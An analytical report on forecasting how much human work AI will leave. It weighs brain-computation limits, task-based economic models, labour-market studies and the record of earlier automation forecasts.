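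The formula also assumes that developers either have the algorithm or don't. Suppose the total has grown tenfold since March 2025. By the end of 2026, two steps would remain before 2030, and the chance before halving would have fallen to between 11% and 14%. Evidence that algorithms had improved in the meantime wouldn't change that figure, because the formula counts only the computation spent.

Evolution also tested new designs all the time, whereas AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Erdil acknowledged in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and unlimited contact with the real world. But evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and much of the selection was for things like immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that an engineer who avoided such waste might, for all anyone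 knows, reduce the effort needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

### When to extrapolate and when to count resources

Erdil's larger claim is that the choice of forecasting method should depend on how well AI already does a task. One method extrapolates from what AI does now and how fast it has improved, as Hanson did with his poll of experts. Another starts from what the task requires: how much computation the brain uses for it, what data is available, and what resources it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, but he prefers to reason from resources for tasks it can't do at all or does very badly.

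Erdil's reason is that a score near zero has no useful trend. In March 2025 he wrote that good benchmarks for remote work and robotics didn't exist, and that if they did, every system would do badly on them. A straight line through those scores might not reach the top for decades or centuries. Yet scores often stay near zero and then climb quickly, as they did when models learned to win Slay the Spire at its base difficulty. Erdil also thinks that people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as present AI with fewer faults. He finds this mistake in several earlier forecasts and in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on output.

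This is a good argument against assuming that AI will still score nothing in ten years on the tasks where it scores nothing today. It is less helpful for predicting which of two untried tasks AI will do first, because the brain does both and so the same proof applies to both. To predict the order, Erdil has to add information about the data available for each task and how long each skill has been evolving.

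### Why the limit gives no date

For decades, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing resources to predict when human-level AI will arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive by 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Carlsmith declined to give a date. He wrote that even if his best guesses are right, they don't imply that human-level AI will arrive soon, because the software may be very hard to create.

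Cotra's forecast shows how much can depend on a single number. She used six comparisons to estimate how much computation training would need. One of them, Epoch AI explains, was the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. She then estimated how fast developers were approaching the required amount, and her median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that the method held up well but that she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year, and they turned out to be about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, her model implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

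Enough computing power may achieve very little by itself. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, and an ordinary computer can simulate them. Yet the recent models described in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours, such as crawling in a zigzag towards a chemical. However, copying a particular nervous system differs from building a machine that does useful work, and developers produced fluent chatbots without a wiring diagram of a human brain.

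Seven weeks after his essay on method, Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue to forecast when AI would automate all remote work. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely, and calculated when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. The answer was seven or eight years if revenue grew exponentially, but centuries if it grew linearly. He settled on a median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten. This doesn't contradict his argument for a limit, but he needed more than that argument to arrive at a date.

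### Bodies, trust and private knowledge

Erdil's conditions concern cognitive tasks, but plumbing is also physical work. The brain shows that a modest amount of computation can control a hand, but not that anyone can manufacture a hand as good at a price a plumbing firm would pay. Erdil expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later than software engineers, because evolution has refined perception and movement for so long. He thinks this only delays automation, since the brain's methods for controlling movement must also fit in the genome. But the robot's body is a separate engineering problem, and he gives no estimate for it comparable to the 10¹⁵ figure.

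Some work may stay with people for reasons of trust, even if it isn't hard for a machine. Erdil expects senior managers to keep their posts for social and legal reasons even where AI greatly increases what they can do, and his prediction that AI will make art excludes art whose audience wants a human artist. Similarly, a program might reproduce a judge's reasoning quite easily while the law still required a judge. An estimate of how much work people will still do has to include the judge's job, and the example of the brain can't show that such jobs will disappear.

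The claim that developers have enough data looks more doubtful. A system trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime still lacks what an employee learns in ten years at a particular firm, such as which supplier delivers late and which colleague to ask about it. Erdil himself says that workplaces are messy and that a shortage of real-world data could hold AI back.

A fairly good reply is that new employees also lack a firm's private knowledge, and they learn it on the job. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same if the firm gave it access and tolerated its early mistakes. Today's systems need more examples than people do, and one firm may not have enough. So private knowledge is an obstacle mainly because no algorithm yet learns as efficiently as a person, and a better algorithm would make it a smaller one.

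### Work beyond one brain

A limit on how hard each task is doesn't limit how much computing the world needs. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten billion brains perform 10²⁵. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 1/2,500 of that. Even if AI became able to do every task, there could be too few chips to do all the work for some years, so firms would use them first where labour costs most. Erdil calculated that spending $10 trillion a year on data centres could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains in about 20 years, if chip prices keep falling at their present rate.

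Many projects also need more than one person. If a thousand engineers spend ten years designing an aircraft, their brains perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, counting nights and weekends. This is far more than one person could do, but it is finite.

We can't use the brain to estimate the difficulty of tasks that no group of people can do. Building a Dyson sphere might take vastly more computation than all human thought so far, or might be impossible. Erdil can reply that nobody is paid to build one, so it isn't part of the human work that remains. That reply works for tasks that people do today, but it works less well if people respond to automation by taking on harder projects with the machines' help, because those projects may be beyond what human brains could have managed alone.

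## The case that there is no fixed list of remaining tasks

Hanson, Narayanan and Erdil mostly argue about how hard the remaining tasks are. Many economists would add that the set of tasks changes as machines take over parts of it. The "lump-of-labour fallacy" is their name for the assumption that people and machines divide a fixed amount of work.

In his July talk, Narayanan gave three examples of jobs that survived the automation of some of their tasks. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Geoff Hinton predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown since. AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet there are about as many translators now as there were then. Narayanan chose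 these examples to make a point, though, and automation did eliminate most lift operators' jobs. His examples show that automating a task needn't reduce employment, but they don't show how often it does.

### Task encroachment

The economist Daniel Susskind uses the phrase "task encroachment" for the way machines gradually and relentlessly take on tasks that only people used to do, in an order nobody can predict. Machines have repeatedly learned to do things that experts said they couldn't. Economists, for example, distinguished routine work, which they thought machines could do, from non-routine work, which they thought machines couldn't, but machines now do some non-routine work too.

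Susskind thinks the lines failed because experts looked at how people do a task. A doctor making a diagnosis relies on judgment that she can't write down as rules, so diagnosis seemed safe from automation. Programmers then built systems that diagnose without that judgment, by comparing a photograph of a patient's complaint with many thousands of others. Similarly, tax software replaced some accountants without offering their personal touch.

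This is a good reason to distrust the next proposed line. It is much less useful for estimating timing, since machines could keep taking over tasks for ten years or for three hundred before reaching the last one. Susskind also comes close to drawing a line himself. He separates understanding another person's feelings, which machines already do well, from sharing them. He sees no progress on sharing feelings and expects none until someone builds an AI that is in some sense conscious.

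### Why people might keep work that machines can do

Susskind then supposes that machines become more productive than people at every economically useful task. He gives three reasons why people might still have paid work.

One reason is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can review 1,000 contracts or teach 10 language lessons, while a person can review one contract or teach half a lesson. The machine is better at both, but each lesson it teaches means 100 fewer contract reviews, while each lesson the person teaches means only two fewer. The economy therefore produces most if the person teaches.

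The machine could teach that half lesson in three minutes, so no employer would pay the person more for an hour's work than three minutes of machine time costs. If machines are scarce and an hour of machine time costs $1,000, the person could earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $2, the limit is 10 cents. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. Susskind accepts this, and some of his models end with wages at zero. The shortage of chips that Erdil expects would keep machine time expensive for a while.

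Another reason is that customers may prefer a human provider. They may like a suit because someone made it by hand, or enjoy watching people test their limits. Human chess is as popular as it has ever been, even though chess programs have long been better than any human player. Someone who is dying may want company from a person who can feel some of what they feel.

People may also think it wrong to let a machine make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison or fire a weapon, however well it decides. Some believe that only a human can be held responsible. Others see a kind of solidarity in being judged by another human.

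In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough nostalgic jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. There are not many priests and judges, so society would have to reserve much more work than theirs.

Susskind doubts that preferences for human work will hold in every case. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses were far better, and people might even come to prefer music made by a machine. Moral objections are stronger, but only when they don't depend on results. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges explain their decisions better would lose that objection if a machine gave better explanations.

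### New tasks

None of this requires new kinds of work to appear, but in the past they often have. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose 2019 account Gans summarises in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, distinguish two effects of technology on the demand for labour: machines displace people from existing tasks, and innovation creates new tasks at which people have a comparative advantage, which brings them back into production. Higher productivity can also increase demand for whatever the industry sells. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that the overall effect can be to raise or lower demand for labour, depending on which force is stronger.

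The best-known measurement of new work comes from David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors. They used the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade to find kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. They estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 did such work.

That figure covers 78 years. If the share of people in the older kinds of work fell steadily from 100% to 40% over that period, it fell by about 1.2% a year. If AI took over half of present work in ten years, or about 6.7% a year, new work would have to appear more than five times as fast as it did after 1940 to make up for the loss. It might, since automation can also speed up invention. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a model economy in which the range of tasks expands as knowledge grows, and gives prompt engineering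 (writing instructions for an AI system) and the production of artificial training data as examples of new tasks. But the link between knowledge and new tasks is an assumption of the model, so the model isn't evidence of how strong that link is in reality.

### Are new tasks really new?

Korinek and Suh use prompt engineering to argue the opposite. A prompt engineer has to:

- decide what output is wanted
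- write a prompt and enter it
- read and evaluate the result
- decide whether to try again
- share the final version

People did all of these things long before chatbots existed. On this view, innovation creates new jobs by recombining elementary tasks that never change.

Korinek and Suh's elementary tasks are much smaller than the tasks listed in O\*NET. For economists, O\*NET lists teaching the theories and methods of the subject as one task. Korinek and Suh break this down into elementary tasks such as recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, understanding students' questions, noticing their expressions and marking problem sets. A machine that could do every elementary task could do today's jobs and any new job people might invent, because the new job would be made up of the same elementary tasks.

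The Census titles are consistent with this. A wind-turbine technician has a new title and works on a new machine, but still climbs, inspects, diagnoses and repairs. Supervising AI agents, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, consists largely of reading, judging and deciding.

A more serious difficulty is that a system can do the parts of a job and still fail to do the job. In Epoch's October trial, for instance, the models met most of the requirements without producing any acceptable work. Korinek and Suh can account for this because they count keeping track of the overall plan as an elementary task. But then any failure to combine the parts becomes a failure at some elementary task, so no new job could count as evidence against their view.

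Nobody has listed the elementary tasks, which are supposed to stay the same, so nobody can say what share of them AI has mastered. Anyone can count the tasks in O\*NET, but that list goes out of date.

Korinek and Suh are probably right that new jobs won't protect people from machines that can do all the old elementary tasks. Until then, new jobs matter more. A job that relies heavily on the elementary tasks machines still do badly can employ many people, even if each of its tasks already existed in 1940.

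### The weakest link

How many people the remaining tasks employ depends partly on how those tasks fit together with the automated ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks in which a weak link holds back the rest. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, machines double their productivity relative to people's about every 24 years, so the economy keeps gaining for decades after a task is automated. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. But the gain from automating one more task is limited while people still do other tasks that the product needs.

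Suppose a firm prepares wills in five steps, with ten people at each step. Each person can handle ten wills a day, so the firm completes 100 a day. AI then takes over the first four steps and can handle 10,000 wills a day at each. The fifth step still requires a person to go through the will with the client and witness the signature.

| What happens | Wills a day | People employed |
|---|---|---|
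| Before AI | 100 | 50 |
| AI does four steps; still 100 clients a day | 100 | 10 |
| AI does four steps; 200 clients a day | 200 | 20 |
| AI does four steps; 500 clients a day | 500 | 50 |
| AI does all five steps | Up to 10,000 | 0 |

A hundredfold improvement in four of the five steps adds nothing to output if nobody moves to the last step, but the firm can complete five times as many wills if the other 40 people move there. AI can do the same tasks in each of the middle three rows, but employment ranges from 10 to 50 because the number of clients differs. The last row shows that the work can disappear abruptly when a machine takes over the last step too.

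Real production is usually less rigid than this, since a firm can often make up for a weakness in one task by doing more of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks can replace one another to some extent, but not easily. Even so, weak tasks can severely limit output. Jones has calculated that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. This assumes that software keeps its present uses, whereas the promised gains from AI come from software taking over tasks now counted elsewhere in the national accounts. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

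Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI makes that third ten times faster and changes nothing else, a job that took 30 hours takes 21, so the engineer is about 1.4 times as productive. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.5. Narayanan argues that the work of deciding and delivering may be growing as coding gets faster.

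### When the last part of a job grows

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks when that would be true. If AI cuts the time a lawyer spends on each case by 90%, clients must bring ten times as many cases to keep the same number of lawyers busy. If they bring three times as many, lawyers' total hours fall by 70%.

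Those figures assume that the lawyer does the remaining tenth just as before. Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that she may do it better. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can think longer about strategy, and a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can spend more time on difficult ones. The remaining work is then worth more, and clients may be willing to pay for more of it.

Pay also depends on which part of a job is automated. Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson on this question. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If a machine does the part that needed the most expertise, more people can do the rest, which may raise employment and lower wages.

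The order of tasks matters too, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues. Two jobs might each have eight steps, four of which AI can do. In the first job, those four steps are consecutive, so a person can hand the work to AI once and take it back once. In the second, they alternate with human steps, so the work changes hands after every step and someone may have to check it each time. Both jobs are 50% exposed to AI, but the first would probably gain much more from it.

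*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification will limit growth more than the cost of automation. It also describes a model by Restrepo in which machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, while people keep plenty of supplementary work. Total wages end up no lower than before, but their share of national income approaches zero.

### What freelancers and office workers are doing

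On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of how AI is changing what clients ask for. According to the study, clients are requesting AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in ways they didn't before. AI-related projects also have bigger budgets.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares AI-related freelance projects with others, using data up to April 2026. Within the same category and month, AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52% higher but advertised hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work put in about 41% more hours over the first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of contracts, so we can't simply multiply them, but they suggest that clients pay more mainly because there is more work to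 do.

That fits the idea that work expands and recombines, but clients with large projects may simply be the ones who ask for AI. Bigger individual projects also don't show whether freelancers as a group have more work. The new combinations may also consist of familiar tasks. Makhana Mornings describes a hypothetical software project that includes a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation, none of which is a new activity.

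UCLA Anderson Review reports on a separate study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. Freelancers seem to have become more interchangeable since ChatGPT launched, because AI helps less experienced people produce work closer to an expert's. A skilled freelancer could therefore find more work available but also more people able to do it.

Similar changes are visible inside firms. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users of ChatGPT. Excluding activities common to many jobs, such as writing and scheduling, 43.5% of the remaining work messages concerned tasks from another occupation. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data that once went to an analyst. The figure was 75% for designers and 56% for legal workers.

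Different workers are now doing existing tasks, which may expand the salesperson's job and shrink the analyst's. A message to ChatGPT doesn't show that the resulting analysis was any good. The figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the messages. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that studies of chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic categories.

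Workers seem to keep using AI for some of the borrowed tasks. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes tasks from other occupations becoming a regular part of how people use AI. A Chinese news report on that research, 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), says that outside tasks a worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of AI activity in April to 25.9% in July, among about 6,200 workers. Part of that rise is automatic, because the list of tasks a worker has tried can only grow. A comparison between workers is more informative. Those who used AI for a given outside task one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so the next month, against 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't.

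### Feasible tasks and remaining jobs

If the economists are right, "how much work is left?" combines two questions: how many tasks AI can do, and how much work people will be paid for. Suppose an occupation takes 100 hours of human work and AI could do 60 of them. Based on technical feasibility alone, 40% of the work would remain, which assumes that firms hand over all 60 hours, gain no extra customers and create no new tasks. But if firms handed over only 40 hours, lower prices brought in 30% more customers, and new tasks added another 10 hours, people would work (100 − 40) × 1.3 + 10 = 88 hours.

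OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study of 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, distinguishes between AI's ability to do an occupation's tasks and the loss of that occupation. An occupation might survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers want a person, an institution needs someone accountable, or lower prices increase demand. Use of AI also doesn't closely follow feasibility. In a national survey, Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained only some of the differences in adoption between tasks, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers used generative AI.

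A forecaster can still measure feasibility by using a list of tasks from a specific date. "What share of the tasks people did in 2026 can AI do?" remains a clear question in 2036, even if half the jobs have changed. An employment forecast needs further assumptions about prices, demand, law and taste. Because employment depends on these factors too, employment figures can't show how difficult tasks are for AI. For example, neither the steady number of translators nor a future fall would show how well AI translates.

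## Whether past progress reveals a limit to difficulty

Suppose a forecaster takes a fixed list of the tasks people do today and records each year what share of them AI still can't do. The share will fall, but it will reach zero only if AI can eventually do even the hardest tasks. The early years of the record might show whether that will happen, or they might look much the same either way. Korinek and Suh built a model that can be used to check this, with one version that has a maximum difficulty for human work and one that doesn't.

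### Ranking tasks by computation

Korinek and Suh give each elementary task a number, *i*, for its complexity. The function Φ(*i*) is the share of tasks whose complexity is *i* or less. An automation index, *I*, rises over time, and machines can do every task with a complexity below it. The share left for people is therefore 1 − Φ(*I*). If 70% of tasks have a complexity of 1,000 or less and the index is 1,000, 30% are left.

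They prefer to measure complexity by the number of operations a machine needs to do a task. This avoids the confusion behind Moravec's paradox, because it leaves out how hard the task feels to people. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

Computation has also grown fairly regularly. The performance of the best chips has doubled about every two years for sixty years, and the computation in leading AI systems doubled about every six months in the decade before the paper. So Korinek and Suh assume that the index grows exponentially at rate *g*.

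Korinek (2023) notes in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* that since the Industrial Revolution, people have moved to more complex work whenever machines took over simpler work, which suggests that there is always something harder to move to. But Korinek also argues, as Erdil does, that a brain is a finite computer, which suggests a limit to how difficult people's work can get.

### Why the remaining share may never reach zero

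In the unbounded version, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very complex tasks. The share left is 1 divided by the index *I* raised to the power λ, so a smaller λ means a thicker tail. Each tenfold rise in the index divides the share left by a constant factor. If λ is 0.3, that factor is about two, so 40% becomes 20%, then 10%, then 5%.

Because the index grows exponentially, the tenfold rises come at equal intervals. Machines therefore take over a constant fraction, λ*g*, of the remaining tasks each year. The remaining share approaches zero but never reaches it.

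In the bounded version, the most complex task has complexity *M*, and the share of tasks left to automate is 1 − log *I* / log *M*, where *I* is the index. If *M* is 10¹⁰, 60% of tasks are left when the index reaches 10⁴, 50% when it reaches 10⁵, and none when it reaches 10¹⁰. Each tenfold rise in the index removes the same number of tasks, so the share left falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date.

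Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all of which start with 39.2% of tasks left:

- Under business as usual, tasks have no maximum complexity and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year. About 32% of all tasks are left after 20 years.
- In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), there is a maximum and machines reach it in 20 years.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, machines reach the maximum in five years.
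- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

Wages keep rising in the business-as-usual scenario, but collapse in both AGI scenarios before machines can do everything. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse early, then start to recover after about nine years, once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

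The 20-year and five-year periods come from Geoff Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. In December 2023, Korinek gave the business-as-usual scenario and each AGI scenario a probability of more than 10%.

These scenarios differ both in speed and in whether tasks have a maximum complexity, so readers could easily mistake fast progress for evidence of a maximum. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines take over about 5% of the remaining tasks in the first year. If the distribution were unbounded and λ*g* were 5%, automation would start at almost the same pace but never finish.

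### Two worlds that start out alike

The following illustration is this report's, not Korinek and Suh's. Each tenfold rise in the index lets machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks in world A and 5% of the original total in world B.

| Tenfold rises in the index | Share left in world A | Share left in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 85% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 75% |
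| 10 | 59.9% | 50% |
| 15 | 46.3% | 25% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

If the index doubles every six months, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months. After five years, the share of tasks left to people differs by only 0.7 percentage points between the two worlds. After 33 years, people in world A still do more than a third of the original tasks, while people in world B do none.

Sampling error would easily hide the early gap. A tester would need about 9,000 randomly drawn tasks for a gap of 0.7 points to equal two standard errors. After ten tenfold rises, about 100 tasks would be enough.

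Even these figures are too hopeful, because they assume the tester already knows the rate is exactly 5%. If machines in world A took over 5.27% of the remaining tasks at each step, 85.0% would be left after three steps, just as in world B. The tester would have to detect a slight curve that, over those three steps, was never more than about 0.3 percentage points away from world B's straight line. Yet world A would still have 34% of its tasks left after twenty steps.

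### Seventy years of automation

The closest thing to a real record comes from Jones and Tonetti, who estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. At first sight, this looks like world A. Machines took over 0.9 percentage points of all tasks a year before 1975 but only 0.4 after 2000, while the share of remaining tasks they took over each year stayed between 1.6% and 1.9%. Had the 1950–75 pace in percentage points continued, machines would have been doing all the tasks by about 2026.

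That counts against a straight line, but a bounded distribution doesn't have to produce one. Korinek and Suh's general formula raises 1 − log *I* / log *M* to a power, β, which they set at 1. If β is 3, progress slows as it approaches the end but still reaches it. The table compares two curves fitted for this illustration, both assuming that the index grew at a constant rate.

| Year | Share left, Jones and Tonetti | Unbounded: 1.7% of the remainder a year | Bounded: β = 3 |
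|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1975 | 45% | 44% | 46% |
| 2000 | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| 2023 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 2050 | – | 12% | 10% |
| 2100 | – | 5% | 2% |

The bounded curve reaches zero in about 2163 and the unbounded one never does, but both stay within about two points of the estimates, which are surely less accurate than that. Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to list the tasks in each sector and label which ones machines did in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also left out tasks that didn't exist in the past, so we can't tell from their figures whether newer tasks are harder to automate.

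Their own forecasts have the same problem. They compare three futures: one in which 3% of tasks always need people, one in which that share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and one in which machines eventually do every task. If machines improve at the pace typical of private business, income per person follows almost the same path in all three for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060.

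### Difficulty may not lie on one scale

If a single index ranks tasks by complexity, a machine that can do one task can do every less complex one. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, came in the same month that the best models fell short of Epoch's standard for everyday work. On such an index, some part of that everyday work must be more complex than anything in the proof. Korinek and Suh could accept this, since keeping track of a plan may take more computation than it seems to. But unless someone measures that computation separately, calling a task more complex means only that it has not yet been automated.

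Other models use more than one scale. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates cognitive tasks, which need a finite amount of computation, from physical ones, which need far more and in some cases an infinite amount. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a task has to be cheap enough both for AI to do and for a person to check, and more computation mainly lowers the cost of doing it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation also depends on the data that people generate while they still do a task, so a rare task might be hard to automate even if it needs little computation.

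If difficulty has several scales, a steady decline in the work left to automate could stop without warning. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts 62.4% of American employment in cognitive occupations and assumes that AI affects only those. If machines took over all of that work at a steady pace and none of the rest, the record would look like world B until 37.6% of the work was left, and then go flat.

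### The index may jump

The yearly record also depends on both how fast the index rises and how many tasks lie at each level, and it doesn't separate the two. If machines take over 5% of all tasks in a year, the index may have risen tenfold through a range where each tenfold rise covers 5% of tasks, or a hundredfold through a range where each tenfold rise covers 2.5%.

Algorithms improve too, so counting chips doesn't solve this. *GATE* cites studies finding that the raw computation needed to train a system to a given score halves every 9 to 16 months, which cuts the requirement by a factor of about 13 to 100 over five years. *GATE* therefore measures "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. This keeps each task's complexity fixed, but the index then depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress.

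We also can't safely assume a constant growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether new capabilities grow in proportion to effective computation or need exponentially more of it for each equal gain. It also describes how AI could speed up AI research, for instance by producing better training data. In world B, a burst of faster research could complete many of the twenty steps in a few years, even if the first three had taken five years.

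Researchers have had a similar argument about time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and found that its steepest point had passed in June 2025. The paper suggests that growth looked exponential because models learned to reason step by step just as earlier methods levelled off. On that account, growth stays exponential only if breakthroughs keep arriving.

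Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone can't rule out either curve. Todd found that even AI experts had underestimated progress, which makes an early plateau less likely but doesn't show where progress will end.

### Nobody can observe the elementary tasks

Without a list of elementary tasks, modellers have to infer how many tasks machines already do. Korinek and Suh start with 60.8% of tasks automated because that share, together with their figure for capital, reproduces the 66% of income that goes to labour. *GATE* sets its starting share to match current spending on computing. These are reasonable ways to set up a simulation, but they infer the share of automated tasks from economic data, so they aren't independent evidence about the tasks.

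*GATE* also allows the share of tasks automated to stay flat as computation grows, until computation comes within a certain distance of the amount needed for full automation. The share then rises to 100%. Users can choose from a wide range of distances because nobody knows the right one. Shortly before the rise begins, a forecaster looking at the flat stretch might conclude that the remaining tasks are out of reach.

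### Data that could separate the worlds

Korinek suggests watching benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics. Investment helps to show how fast the index is rising, but only tests show which tasks it has passed. Economic statistics respond late. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same readings for mid-2026, when they estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks. Almost all of the difference in economic results appears after 2027, but on the curves they use, the affected share would already be about 16% in the modest scenario and 24% in the extreme one by mid-2027. Measuring tasks would therefore reveal the speed of change sooner than measuring output, though all three scenarios assume the same ceiling.

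To tell world A from world B, testers would need a large random sample of tasks, chosen before anyone knew which ones AI could do. They would need to record how much effective computation each task took when AI first succeeded at it, and keep the tasks AI had not yet done in the sample. Each tenfold increase in effective computation would bring the same number of first successes in world B, but a shrinking number in world A.

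Testers wouldn't have to wait the full 33 years to observe every step. They could run old models on the same list, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. If computation has kept doubling every six months, those models span between four and five tenfold increases in computation. Testers could also look slightly ahead by letting today's best model run for longer. *GATE* estimates that a hundredfold increase in running computation is equivalent to a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training computation, which would bring the total to about six tenfold steps. If the testers had to estimate the rate from the same data, the two worlds would differ by at most about 1.3 points over that range, and detecting the difference would take roughly 3,000 tasks.

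A result like that would describe only the tasks the index had passed. For the tasks above it, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on a machine's success, such as an estimate of how much computation the brain uses for each one. If systems with far more computation and data than a brain failed at a task, that would seem to support world A. But Erdil already attributes such failures to poor algorithms, so the failure would count only if researchers had a separate reason to think the algorithms were good enough.

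## How earlier forecasts of what AI would do next turned out

For more than twenty years, economists and AI researchers have tried to predict which tasks machines would take over next, and many of their predictions can now be checked. A forecast can be wrong about speed or about order. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master tasks A, B and C after 10, 20 and 40 years. If they take 5, 10 and 20 years, she was wrong about speed but could still have told a student which skill would last longest. If they take 40, 20 and 10 years, her average was exactly right, but she would have told the student that C would last longest when machines mastered it first.

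### Tasks a programmer could write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave economists the distinction between routine and non-routine work. They reasoned that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down every step. Programmers could do this for record-keeping and repetitive assembly, but not for medical diagnosis, legal writing, cleaning buildings or driving trucks, because people can't fully explain how they do those tasks.

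The rule dividing routine from non-routine tasks explained the past well. Between 1960 and 1998, American work shifted away from routine tasks, especially in industries that adopted computers quickly. The rule was less successful as a forecast. AI now does a good deal of legal drafting and some diagnosis, while people still do most of the cleaning. The rule classed all of these tasks as non-routine, so it could not be used to predict that machines would take on the office work first.

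### Driving

Levy and Murnane (2004) applied the same reasoning to cars in *The New Division of Labor*. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of other cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone will do. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine discovering a set of rules that could reproduce the driver's behavior.

The evidence at the time supported the prediction that driving would be hard to automate. In March 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one completed about seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and six completed a mock city course with traffic in 2007. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

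Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules for driving. Engineers instead combined detailed maps and laser sensors with software that learned from examples. Computer programs in 2004 usually needed explicit rules, and Levy and Murnane wrongly assumed that any machine would.

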